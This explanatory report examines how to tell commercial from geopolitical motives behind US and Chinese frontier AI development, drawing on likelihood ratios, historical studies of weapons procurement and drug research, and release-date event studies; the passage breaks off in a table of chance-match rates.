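# How to tell commercial from geopolitical motives in the race to build frontier AI

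## The two races and why their motives are hard to separate

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that run on servers they control, while the Chinese ones mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

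Frontier AI companies take part in two races at once. In the commercial race, they compete for customers, capital, staff and market position. In the interstate race, the United States and China compete for national power through AI. Both races give a company a reason to train its next model quickly, so an observer can infer very little from speed alone about which race the company thinks it is in.

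A commercial motive is a reason to speed up that would hold even if the rival's nationality were irrelevant. A geopolitical motive depends on which country leads, regardless of who gets the revenue. A rival's nationality isn't enough to tell the two apart, because Chinese developers also have customers and shareholders. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put its market value that July at $65 billion, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. American businesses use Chinese models too. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast discussion, R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said that companies tell him privately they are uneasy about Chinese open models but use them anyway because they cost 5% as much as American ones.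 An American developer that hurries out a cheaper model to win those customers back is reacting to China, but its motive is commercial because it would do the same if the rival were from any other country.

### Motive, justification and effect

A company's motive is the reason it acts, without which it would act differently. Its justification is the reason it gives others. The effect is what its actions cause, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a developer builds a huge data center. Its executives may want the capacity because customers are waiting for it, and they may tell a Senate committee that the site will keep America ahead of China. The site may also add to American computing power. That effect wouldn't prove that the justification was sincere, and the justification could be true even if the motive was selfish.

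Much of the argument about the AI race conflates these. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically any mental task a person can.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. That is reasonable to suspect, but the official was inferring a motive from a weak justification, and Altman may simply have believed a bad rumor.

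Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a harder case. In 2024 he published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, warning that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. These investments don't reveal his motive, because he would have made them whether he believed the essay or wrote it to attract investors.

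Two companies can also appeal to America's interest to support opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic says that America needs tighter export controls, meaning government limits on selling chips, equipment or models abroad. Both companies may be sincere, but each argument also suits the company making it, since Nvidia wants to sell in China and the controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

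### How the race story grew

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Language models had no mass market then. In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.

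Washington was already treating AI as a contest with China before companies had a mass-market product to compete over, so the commercial boom can't have created the idea of a race between the two countries from nothing. But industry contributed to it. A year before the controls, the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had called for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes that commission as "stacked with industry insiders".

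After ChatGPT's release, AGI became the supposed finish line. Some officials came to think that it was close and that whoever reached it first would keep a lasting advantage. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

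DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 frightened politicians and investors in the same week, for different reasons. The model came out on the day that President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. It performed competitively on a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed. Within days, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was relaying talk of a "Sputnik moment", and on January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, according to Liu and Widder (2026) in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*.

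That July the administration published its AI Action Plan under the tagline "Winning the Race". It had also decided to let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how this irritated Washington's national security experts. So even within government, people who wanted to win the race disagreed about whether that meant selling chips to China or withholding them.

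In late 2026 the American and Chinese governments are both competing and talking. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that they would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety, and that only the American lead made this possible. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July set off another round of alarm. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and were due to continue their discussion of AI in Shenzhen in November.

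### How far behind Chinese models are

The newest figure for how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the strongest open-weight model as of December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available proprietary model to match its score on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

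A lag like this grows each day until the next strong Chinese release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China is ahead among models that anyone can download. The comparison leaves out unreleased models.

Other methods give larger numbers. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put that model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed a technique from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

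p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability (one half when the two are equal). CAISI fitted these values to the results and reported them on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek's model came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, which works out to roughly twelve times the odds on any given task.

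DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of only about two months. The estimates differ mostly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% against 78% on a software test that CAISI had kept private. A developer can tune a model toward public tests, deliberately or not, but can't do so with tests it has never seen. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and published its method.

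Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap in offensive hacking was four to seven months in July 2026 and has stayed roughly the same since, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute.

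Some analysts reject the whole range. After Kimi K3 appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China "has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). By contrast, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that China could lag by up to nine months as export controls take effect and American companies crack down on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

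A gap of three to eight months does not settle the question of motive. It is small enough that an executive could honestly fear being overtaken by China. But it also means that Anthropic, whose model led in early December, is more likely to be overtaken next month by another American company than by a Chinese one.

### Who believes what

The best-known case that the China story serves the companies is *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, and three co-authors. One of the co-authors also wrote the Transformer article, much of which is based on the paper. They argue that technology companies and investors have invoked China to win military contracts, public money and lighter regulation, and that the story fits Chinese policy poorly. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates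 on spreading AI through ordinary industries. Beijing also hasn't moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state push for AGI would need.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution most directly makes the companion claim that the race that matters is among American companies. In the Brookings discussion, he said that American developers are racing to reach AGI first and that this race drives their enormous spending on computing. He cited estimates that the spending would reach a trillion dollars or more the following year. On the same program, Edelman called race talk in the United States a rationalization of policy after the fact, but he was speaking of government policy. He also thought that the idea of a race was more deeply built into politics in China than in America.

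The weak point in this argument is inferring that people are insincere because their claim is false. If China isn't racing to AGI, American executives who say it is are wrong, but they may sincerely believe it. Profiting from a belief isn't evidence of pretending to hold it, either. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers" and reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, which would worry a reasonable competitor whatever the Chinese government plans.

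Others think that Chinese capability is a real danger and that American companies are sincerely acting on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect AI to eventually do most AI research. The leader would then improve faster than its rivals, and even a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. The leader could use its models for weapons and cyberattacks, and disarm its opponents with little harm to itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued along these lines that democracies must have better models than China. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive, so a three-month gap would not reassure someone who accepts this reasoning.

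The argument is coherent, but most of the evidence that companies act on it comes from their own statements. It also works just as well for companies as for countries. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Someone who believes that whoever gets there first will stay ahead permanently has both a commercial and a geopolitical motive, and may not be able to say which one is driving their decisions.

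This is roughly where the third view begins, that both motives operate and strengthen each other. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. For example, export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials took this as grounds for more controls. Liu and Widder compared official and online discussion of DeepSeek in both countries and did not look inside companies, so their study is better evidence for the loop than for any claim about what executives want. Rendall and colleagues worry that an American sprint to superintelligence could similarly provoke China to start racing, which it does not yet seem bent on doing.

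### What turns on the answer

If companies are hurrying mainly because of one another, a domestic rule could relieve much of the pressure without China's consent, because each developer could slow down knowing that its nearest competitors had to do the same. If they are hurrying because of China, that rule would not remove their reason to hurry and might strengthen it. They would need an agreement between the United States and China instead, with a way to check that both comply.

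Because the two remedies affect each other, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, prefer to ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If the derived part is large and American companies can cut it off, a domestic slowdown might reduce the American lead only slightly, and a company that refused to slow down because of China would have a weaker excuse. The same refusal could be sincere if the homegrown part is large.

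## What makes a piece of evidence tell the motives apart

The way to look for a motive is to ask what would happen without it. Suppose every Chinese AI developer closed tomorrow and the Chinese government lost interest in AI. If an American company would then take longer over its next model, China was part of its reason to hurry. Now suppose the company's American rivals closed and the Chinese developers carried on. If the company would then slow down, it was hurrying at least partly because of competitors at home.

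Nobody can run these experiments, but they suggest looking for cases where one kind of pressure is weak or missing and the other isn't.

Imagining that the Chinese developers closed is a crude test of motive, because their closure would remove both a threat to American power and some very cheap competition. A cleaner test changes only the rival's nationality. Suppose Moonshot AI, with the same models, prices and customers, were a company in Toronto. An American developer with a purely commercial motive would react to it exactly as before, while one with a purely geopolitical motive would worry less about it. The opposite test keeps the threat but removes the commercial competition. If China's best model were a military system that nobody could buy, a company that cared only about revenue would have little reason to respond to it.

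Asking whether a company would keep up its pace if its American rivals closed has a similar flaw. A company with no rivals left might still hurry for commercial reasons, because a better model could bring in customers who have no use for today's, and because the investors who paid for its data centers want a return. So a company that would have moved just as fast without OpenAI isn't necessarily thinking about China.

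### Four hypotheses

A company can have both motives, and they can combine in different ways. This gives four hypotheses about why it hurries. They predict different behavior when one reason disappears and the other stays.

| Hypothesis | Only the commercial reason disappears | Only the geopolitical reason disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial only | Slows down | Same speed |
| Geopolitical only | Same speed | Slows down |
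| Either is sufficient alone | Same speed | Same speed |
| Both are needed | Slows down | Slows down |

Most arguments about the AI race consider only the top two rows, but a company may have both motives, and either might be enough to make it hurry. Proof of one motive therefore doesn't rule out the other. An email in which a chief executive tells staff to ship a model before Google's next launch would be good evidence that competition matters to the company, but it wouldn't show that the talk about China was a cover story. A company that would have hurried anyway because of China also has customers to lose, so its executives would write emails like that too. Similarly, a private memo about the Chinese military wouldn't show that the company had no commercial motive.

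The lower two rows also matter for policy. If either motive is sufficient to make companies hurry, removing their reason to hurry would take both a domestic rule that relieved the commercial pressure and an agreement with China. If both motives are needed, either measure would be enough.

The two motives can speed a company up by different amounts. For example, one might bring a launch forward by a month and the other by a week. It is therefore useful to call a company's motive "mainly commercial" if losing the commercial reason would slow it down more than losing the geopolitical one, and "mainly geopolitical" in the opposite case. Neither label fits a company if either motive alone would be enough to make it hurry.

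### When the Chinese rival is also a competitor

The hardest case is a company that visibly reacts to a Chinese developer, because that developer also competes for its customers. The table below separates the rival's nationality from what the company stands to lose.

| | Customers and revenue are at stake | National power is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| American rival | A company cuts prices because a cheaper American model is taking its customers | A company opposes an American rival's open-weight release because the Chinese army could download it |
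| Chinese rival | A company cuts prices because a cheaper Chinese model is taking its customers | A company builds defenses, at a loss, against a Chinese hacking system that isn't for sale |

A rival's nationality doesn't establish whether a company's motive is commercial or geopolitical. A report that an American company rushed out a model after a DeepSeek release is evidence that the company was reacting to a Chinese rival, but its motive could still be either one. Evidence that the company was worried about investors wouldn't point to a geopolitical motive either. An executive who wanted to avoid a fall in the share price like Nvidia's after DeepSeek released R1 would have a commercial motive.

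To tell the motives apart, an observer has to compare cases. If a company reacts just as strongly to a French model as to an equally good and cheap Chinese one, the commercial explanation is enough. If it reacts more strongly to the Chinese model, that is some evidence of a geopolitical motive, but only if the two models are alike. If the Chinese model is open-weight and the French one isn't, the company might just be reacting to the free downloads. The most useful comparisons involve Chinese progress that doesn't take customers from the company, since a purely commercial company would mostly ignore it.

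Some cases could go in either column. A company that bids for a Pentagon contract may want both the revenue and a stronger American military. The company that opposes its rival's open-weight release belongs in the right column only if it really is worried about the Chinese army, since the objection would also be a convenient way to hold back a competitor.

### Likelihood ratios

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

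LR = P(E | commercial) / P(E | geopolitical)

P(E | commercial) is the probability of seeing an observation E if the motive is mainly commercial, and P(E | geopolitical) is the probability of seeing it if the motive is mainly geopolitical. If the ratio of the two is 1, the observation doesn't help tell the motives apart. Speed has a ratio close to 1 because it is about equally likely under either motive.

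To combine several observations, an observer starts with the odds that seemed right beforehand and multiplies them by each ratio in turn:

new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be mainly commercial or mainly geopolitical, so the odds are 1 to 1. The company then releases a model within days of an American rival. The observer would expect this 60% of the time from a commercial company and 40% of the time from a geopolitical one, a ratio of 1.5. Next, the company's prospectus names American companies as its chief competitors (80% against 60%, a ratio of about 1.33). Finally, the company moves just as fast on a product that has no Chinese rival (50% against 25%, a ratio of 2). The three ratios multiply to 4, so the odds are now 4 to 1 that the motive is mainly commercial, a probability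 of 80%.

Of these observations, the prospectus is the most likely under the commercial hypothesis, but it is also the weakest evidence because a company with geopolitical motives would probably write the same thing. The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting odds. A reader who began at 1 to 4 against the commercial hypothesis would finish at even odds after seeing the same evidence.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the observations are independent under each hypothesis. Suppose the release date and the prospectus both reflect a single fact, that the company sells mostly to businesses choosing between American suppliers. Once the observer has seen the release date, the prospectus is equally likely under both hypotheses, so its ratio drops from 1.33 to 1. The combined ratio falls to 3, or a probability of 75%. If the same fact also explains much of the third observation,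 whose ratio drops from 2 to 1.2, the combined ratio is 1.8, or about 64%. The release date alone would have given 60%. Similarly, if a dozen articles all rely on one leaked pitch deck, those after the first add almost no evidence.

A likelihood ratio also compares only two hypotheses. Suppose all four start with a 25% chance, and the only evidence is the company's speed on the product with no Chinese rival. Using invented numbers again, suppose that speed has a probability of 50% if the motive is commercial only or if either motive is sufficient, and 25% under the other two hypotheses. After the observation, "commercial only" and "either is sufficient" each have a one in three chance, and the other two each have a one in six chance. The purely geopolitical explanation is now less likely, but the observation doesn't separate a company that doesn't care about China from one that has two good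 reasons to hurry. To separate those, the observer needs a case where the commercial reason is missing, such as national security work that loses money and brings in no other business.

### Van Evera's four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence similarly, but without the arithmetic, in his 1997 *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*. He asked whether the evidence is certain to appear if a hypothesis is true, and whether it would appear only if that hypothesis is true. Together, the two answers give four kinds of test. In the table, the hypothesis is that a company has a geopolitical motive, so a ratio above 1 favors that motive. The probabilities are again invented.

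| Test | Chance of the evidence with the motive | Chance without it | Ratio if the evidence turns up | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to stay in contention. A company that fears Chinese power should protect its models from Chinese spies, and if it didn't, its warnings about China would be hard to believe. Good security is only weak evidence of that fear, though, because theft would also hurt the company's business.

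An example of a smoking gun would be confidential board minutes in which the directors turn down a profitable deal only because it would help China. Few companies without a geopolitical motive would produce such a record, so finding one would be strong evidence of that motive. But most companies with the motive wouldn't produce one either, so an outsider learns very little from failing to find it.

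A chief executive's speech about China is "straw in the wind" evidence, meaning that it changes the odds only slightly, whichever motive it supports. Nearly all the public evidence about AI companies is of this kind, and an argument that combines many such pieces depends heavily on their being independent.

A doubly decisive test would settle the question either way. The closest thing to one would be a verified agreement that ended the Chinese threat but left American developers free to compete with one another. A company with purely geopolitical motives would then slow down, while one with purely commercial motives would not. But a company that would race for either motive alone would not slow down either, so the test could not distinguish it from a purely commercial one.

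### Cheap talk and costly signals

Statements about motives are weak evidence when the speaker gives up nothing by making them, which economists call cheap talk. A company that wants lighter regulation may tell a Senate committee that it wants to keep America ahead, just as a company with that goal would. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice someone without the professed motive would be unlikely to make.

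A little algebra shows when an act qualifies. Let c be what the act costs the company, b what the company gains if people believe it is patriotic, and v the value it places on the act's benefit to the United States, all in dollars. A purely commercial company will act if b is greater than c. A company that also has a geopolitical motive will act if b + v is greater than c. The act distinguishes them only when

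b < c < b + v

For ordinary testimony, c is close to zero, so both companies testify. Now suppose that a company gives up $50 million of sales in China. If the gesture helps it win federal contracts worth an extra $500 million in profit, a purely commercial company would make it too. If the goodwill is worth only $10 million, a purely commercial company would keep the sales, while one that put a value of $60 million on denying China the technology would still give them up. (These figures are invented.)

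An action is stronger evidence of a geopolitical motive the more a company without that motive would lose, on balance, by taking it. This net loss is easy to confuse with the total amount spent. A data center may cost tens of billions of dollars, but a developer that expects enough customers would build it for commercial reasons alone. Anthropic's support for export controls is also weak evidence, because the company stands to gain from them. A request from Nvidia for tighter limits on its own sales to China would be much stronger evidence.

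Even a decision that costs a company money can have a commercial motive. A company might refuse Chinese customers because it fears theft or expects the US government to ban the sales soon. The lost revenue rules out the simplest commercial explanation, but an observer still has to check for less obvious ones.

### Kurth on weapons contracts

Researchers studying the Cold War faced a similar problem. The official reason for buying new American weapons was the Soviet threat, but the companies that built them also needed orders, and both explanations predicted more weapons. James Kurth, a political scientist, looked for evidence that fit one explanation better than the other, and found it in the timing of the contracts and in which companies won them.

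In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*, Kurth (1972) argued that a large production line that is running out of work gets a new contract, usually for something similar to what it was already building. He called this the follow-on imperative and later gave Congress an updated version, published in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). In the official account, by contrast, a military service decides that it needs a weapon, several companies bid, and the most cost-effective design normally wins.

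Kurth charted when the main contracts on nine major aerospace production lines began and ended between 1960 and 1977. As one contract finished, the next usually went into production within a year. New aircraft needed about three years of development, and the award tended to come about that long before the old production was due to stop. Boeing went from the Minuteman missile to Minuteman III, and Lockheed's missile division from Polaris to Poseidon to Trident. By Kurth's count, the follow-on imperative could explain both the choice of production line and the type of product in 15 of 17 major contracts.

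Kurth anticipated the objection that most contracts would be follow-ons even if the government chose purely on merit, because a company that has just built a missile is probably the best one to build the next. He replied that in at least three cases the board that judged the bids had preferred another company on technical grounds, and higher officials had overruled it. The board wanted Boeing for the F-111 fighter-bomber, but the contract went to General Dynamics. It also wanted Boeing for the C-5A transport plane, which went to Lockheed, and Martin for the Apollo moon program, which went to North American.

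Those three cases are better evidence than the 15 out of 17. The merit explanation also predicts many follow-ons, so the likelihood ratio of the overall count may not be far above 1, but it doesn't predict that officials will reject the technically preferred bid. The officials may still have had reasons other than an idle factory. Kurth pointed out that six of the nine lines were in California, Texas and New York, which have many electoral votes. His count also depends on some generous matching, such as treating the F-111 as the successor to a bomber, the B-58, a match he admitted was less certain. And he charted the contracts against production lines but not against Soviet deployments, so he didn't test the threat explanation in as much detail.

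Kurth later put limits on his own theory. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) compared strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations of the major weapons decisions under Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. The economic explanation accounted for many of them, but it didn't easily fit the decision to build missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which strategic and bureaucratic explanations fit better. He concluded that no single theory was enough.

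Yet Minuteman III and Poseidon, both missiles of exactly this type, are on his 1977 list of follow-on contracts. The two findings are compatible because they explain different things. The need to keep a production line busy can explain why Boeing got the order, while military strategy explains why the missile carried several warheads. Similarly, rivalry with China might help explain why an AI company wants a powerful model at all, while competition with another American company might explain why it launches the model on a particular day.

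### Cockburn and Henderson on drug research

Economics textbooks often illustrate competition in research with two drug companies racing for a patent. If the winner takes everything, each company has to speed up when the other does, and both end up spending too much. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest*, tested whether drug companies behave this way.

Ten companies, five American and five European, gave Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson confidential figures on individual research programs over more than 17 years. Together the companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, according to Cockburn's later account in OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), a collection from the Office of Health Economics in Britain. The method amounts to fitting an equation of roughly this form:

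spending this year = a × own spending last year + b × rivals' spending + c × scientific opportunity + other factors

If companies race by matching one another's spending, b should be clearly positive. The term for scientific opportunity accounts for events such as a university discovery, which can make every company invest at once even if none of them is watching the others. Cockburn and Henderson measured scientific opportunity partly by finding the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treating their publication as a possible trigger for investment by every company.

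They found that spending was only very weakly correlated across companies, and that this correlation disappeared once they allowed for technological opportunity. The best predictor of a company's spending on a program was its spending the year before. They also found that a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive, apparently because it learned from them. If the companies had been racing, it should have been less productive, because its competitors' discoveries would have left fewer for it to make.

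These results don't prove that the companies ignored each other. Cockburn pointed out that a runner who starts 20 meters behind an equally good opponent may sensibly give up. The two runners' efforts then wouldn't rise together, even though each was responding to the other. The sample was also small and covered only drug discovery, not development or testing.

Their reason for measuring scientific opportunity applies directly to AI. When two developers release similar models in the same month, each may be reacting to the other, or both may have received the same new chips or read the same research. An observer who doesn't check for shared causes will often see a race where there is none. The finding that drug companies don't race is harder to apply to AI, because Cockburn described drug research as having many prizes, whereas some AI executives believe that the first company to reach a certain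 point will stay ahead for good. Annual budgets can also fail to reveal a race over release dates, since a developer could spend exactly what it had planned and still bring its launch forward by a week.

### Action and reaction in arms races

Political scientists have asked a similar question about whole countries. Does a government buy weapons because its rival does, or for reasons of its own? The usual starting point is a pair of equations from Lewis Fry Richardson:

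dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' stocks of arms, and the left-hand sides are how fast those stocks are changing. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other. The terms with a and b represent the burden of the arms each country already has, and g and h cover everything else, such as ambition or an old grudge. In an action-reaction race, k and l are positive, while both are zero if the causes are entirely domestic.

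The reaction terms have been surprisingly hard to find. *Arms Race Modeling* tested statistically whether one side's past spending helps to predict the other's in 12 pairs of countries commonly said to have been in arms races. In most pairs, the two sides' spending was independent. Most quantitative research on the United States and the Soviet Union has concluded that domestic forces drove what each side bought.

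That result puzzled Adam Aboughoushe, because under standard deterrence theory each side must keep up with the other's nuclear forces. In his 1992 dissertation, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, he suggested that researchers had been adding together kinds of weapon that should be studied separately. He divided the nuclear competition into smaller races between particular kinds of weapon and tested them with a more elaborate model than Richardson's. He found no interaction between the two countries in total warheads from 1967 to 1984. But he found that each side did react to the other in submarine-launched warheads from 1972 to 1987, and that there was a strong but lopsided interaction in land-based missiles between 1960 and 1971.

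These annual data series are short, and splitting a race into parts gives a researcher more chances to find a pattern by luck. Even so, a study of AI companies' total spending could miss a sharp reaction to China in one area, such as hacking or coding tools.

The dispute has continued since the Cold War. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in 2021, argues against the idea that the United States led a mindless cycle of action and reaction. But a country's motives aren't necessarily domestic just because it didn't react to its rival year by year. A government that expects a threat to last for decades may build weapons at a steady rate, whatever its rival has done recently. An AI company that is afraid of China might likewise always go as fast as it can, so Chinese releases wouldn't visibly change its schedule.

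### Whether a company can have a motive

One objection to this whole line of inquiry is that organizations don't have motives the way people do. At an AI company, the chief executive may worry about Beijing while the sales staff worry about OpenAI. Investors want a return, and some engineers mainly want to build something nobody has built before. A launch date comes out of bargaining among all of them, so there may be no single reason for it.

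The counterfactual definition avoids most of this because it doesn't require the company to have a mind. The test is whether the launch would have come later if China had not been a factor. That question can have an answer however messy the bargaining was. The answer can differ between decisions, since sales staff may have the most say over prices and the chief executive over what the company asks of Congress.

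The definition works less well over long periods. It is much easier to answer questions about next month's launch than about why the company exists, because some employees may have joined, and some investors may have put in money, because they were worried about China. Without China, the company might have developed differently over the last ten years, or might not exist.

A drawback of defining motives this way is that the answer may provide little evidence of anyone's sincerity. An executive can be deeply worried about the Chinese military and still make every decision that a purely commercial rival would have made.

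## Whether release dates follow American or Chinese competitors

Kurth looked for the motive behind weapons contracts partly in their timing, and the timing of AI launches might also reveal motives. If OpenAI releases a model early because Google has just released one, commercial competition has influenced the date. If American companies kept bringing launches forward after Chinese releases that threatened none of their sales, that would be evidence of a geopolitical motive. But AI companies release so many models that launches often fall close together by chance.

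### When a launch counts as a response

A launch is a response to a rival if the company changed the date because of that rival. Launching soon after the rival isn't enough to show this, because an observer also needs some idea of when the company would otherwise have launched, which companies rarely publish. The best evidence is a record of the old date, the new date and the reason for the change. An executive's promise to speed up is weaker evidence, because the launch may have been due anyway.

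Companies sometimes respond to a competitor without bringing a launch forward. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI published open-weight models that August. If DeepSeek prompted that decision, the response took more than six months, and comparing launch dates would not have revealed it.

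A company might even respond to a rival's release by delaying its own. *Racing to Release* (2026) studied models that people had adapted from existing open models and shared on the website Hugging Face, and found that those released in crowded periods tended to get less recognition. Hobbyists' models are very different from GPT-5, but if large developers see the same effect, some will avoid a rival's launch week.

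Launch dates are also much better evidence of commercial motives than of geopolitical ones. Launching a day before a rival can win headlines and perhaps customers, but it makes almost no difference to national power. A company that feared China would care more about gaining months than days. It might respond to a Chinese release by buying more chips or starting a training run sooner, and the resulting model would appear long afterward. So if American launches never closely follow Chinese ones, that is only weak evidence against a geopolitical motive.

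### How an event study works

An event study tests whether something unusual happens around a given type of event. Economists mostly use it to study share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), for example, measured stock returns around 29 frontier model releases and 36 lesser ones, in windows of two to six trading days. The same method can test whether one company's launches cluster around another's.

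The observer begins by listing every release that counts, under rules fixed in advance, and those rules can determine the result. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) built a list for a study of financial markets, using the announcement date on each developer's web page where possible. It left out Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent because their releases for English-speaking audiences were more minor. That was reasonable for its purpose, but anyone who reused the list to look for responses to China would find too few.

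The observer next has to choose a window, such as the day of a rival's launch and the three days after it, before looking at the dates. A window chosen afterwards can be stretched to include a favorite example. Launches meant to beat a rival's need a separate window before the rival's date.

The observer then counts how many of the company's launches fall in the window after an American rival's launch, and how many after a Chinese one. To interpret these counts, the observer needs to know how many matches chance would produce. A computer can estimate this by shifting the company's whole calendar by a random number of weeks, keeping the rivals' dates fixed, counting the matches again, and repeating this thousands of times. If only 2% of the shifted calendars have at least as many matches as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

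Shifting all the company's release dates by the same number of whole weeks preserves its habit of launching on, say, Thursdays, as well as the gaps between launches. The gaps matter because a company can produce bursts of releases even without a rival. *Real Option AI* (2025) describes a theoretical developer that often issues cheap, reversible patches and occasionally, after a quiet spell, makes a big change that is hard to undo.

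The shifted calendars don't rule out shared causes of the kind Cockburn and Henderson checked for in drug research. Two companies may launch in the same week just because both want to announce something before a holiday.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Suppose a company has n rivals, each of which launches a model every T days, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them launches in a window of w days is

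P = 1 − (1 − w/T)ⁿ

If five rivals each release a model every eight weeks, a company that paid no attention to them would still launch within four days after one of their releases about 31% of the time (1 − (1 − 4/56)⁵). Longer windows make such coincidences much more common.

| Length of window | Chance that at least one of the five rivals launches in it |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 9% |
| 4 days | 31% |
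| 7 days | 49% |
| 14 days | 76% |

Press coverage often treats much longer gaps as signs of a race. *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up* (Goldman, 2024) said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, came "just a month" after OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed how intensely the companies were competing. The gap was 38 days, and under the same assumptions, a window that long contains at least one rival launch more than 99% of the time.

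The eight-week figure is invented, and important releases are probably less frequent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measured how often leading developers improve on their previous benchmark results. The typical interval ranged from 2.6 to 4.8 months across the five American companies it counted as having held the frontier since 2023, with OpenAI and Anthropic the fastest. If five rivals released at those rates, at least one launch would fall in a given four-day window 13% to 23% of the time.

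American and Chinese rivals also need separate base rates, because a company's release dates will match the larger group's more often by luck. The next example assumes three American rivals and two Chinese ones, each releasing every eight weeks, and a company with 20 launches of its own. The observed match counts are invented.

| | American rivals | Chinese rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a launch matches by luck | 20% | 14% |
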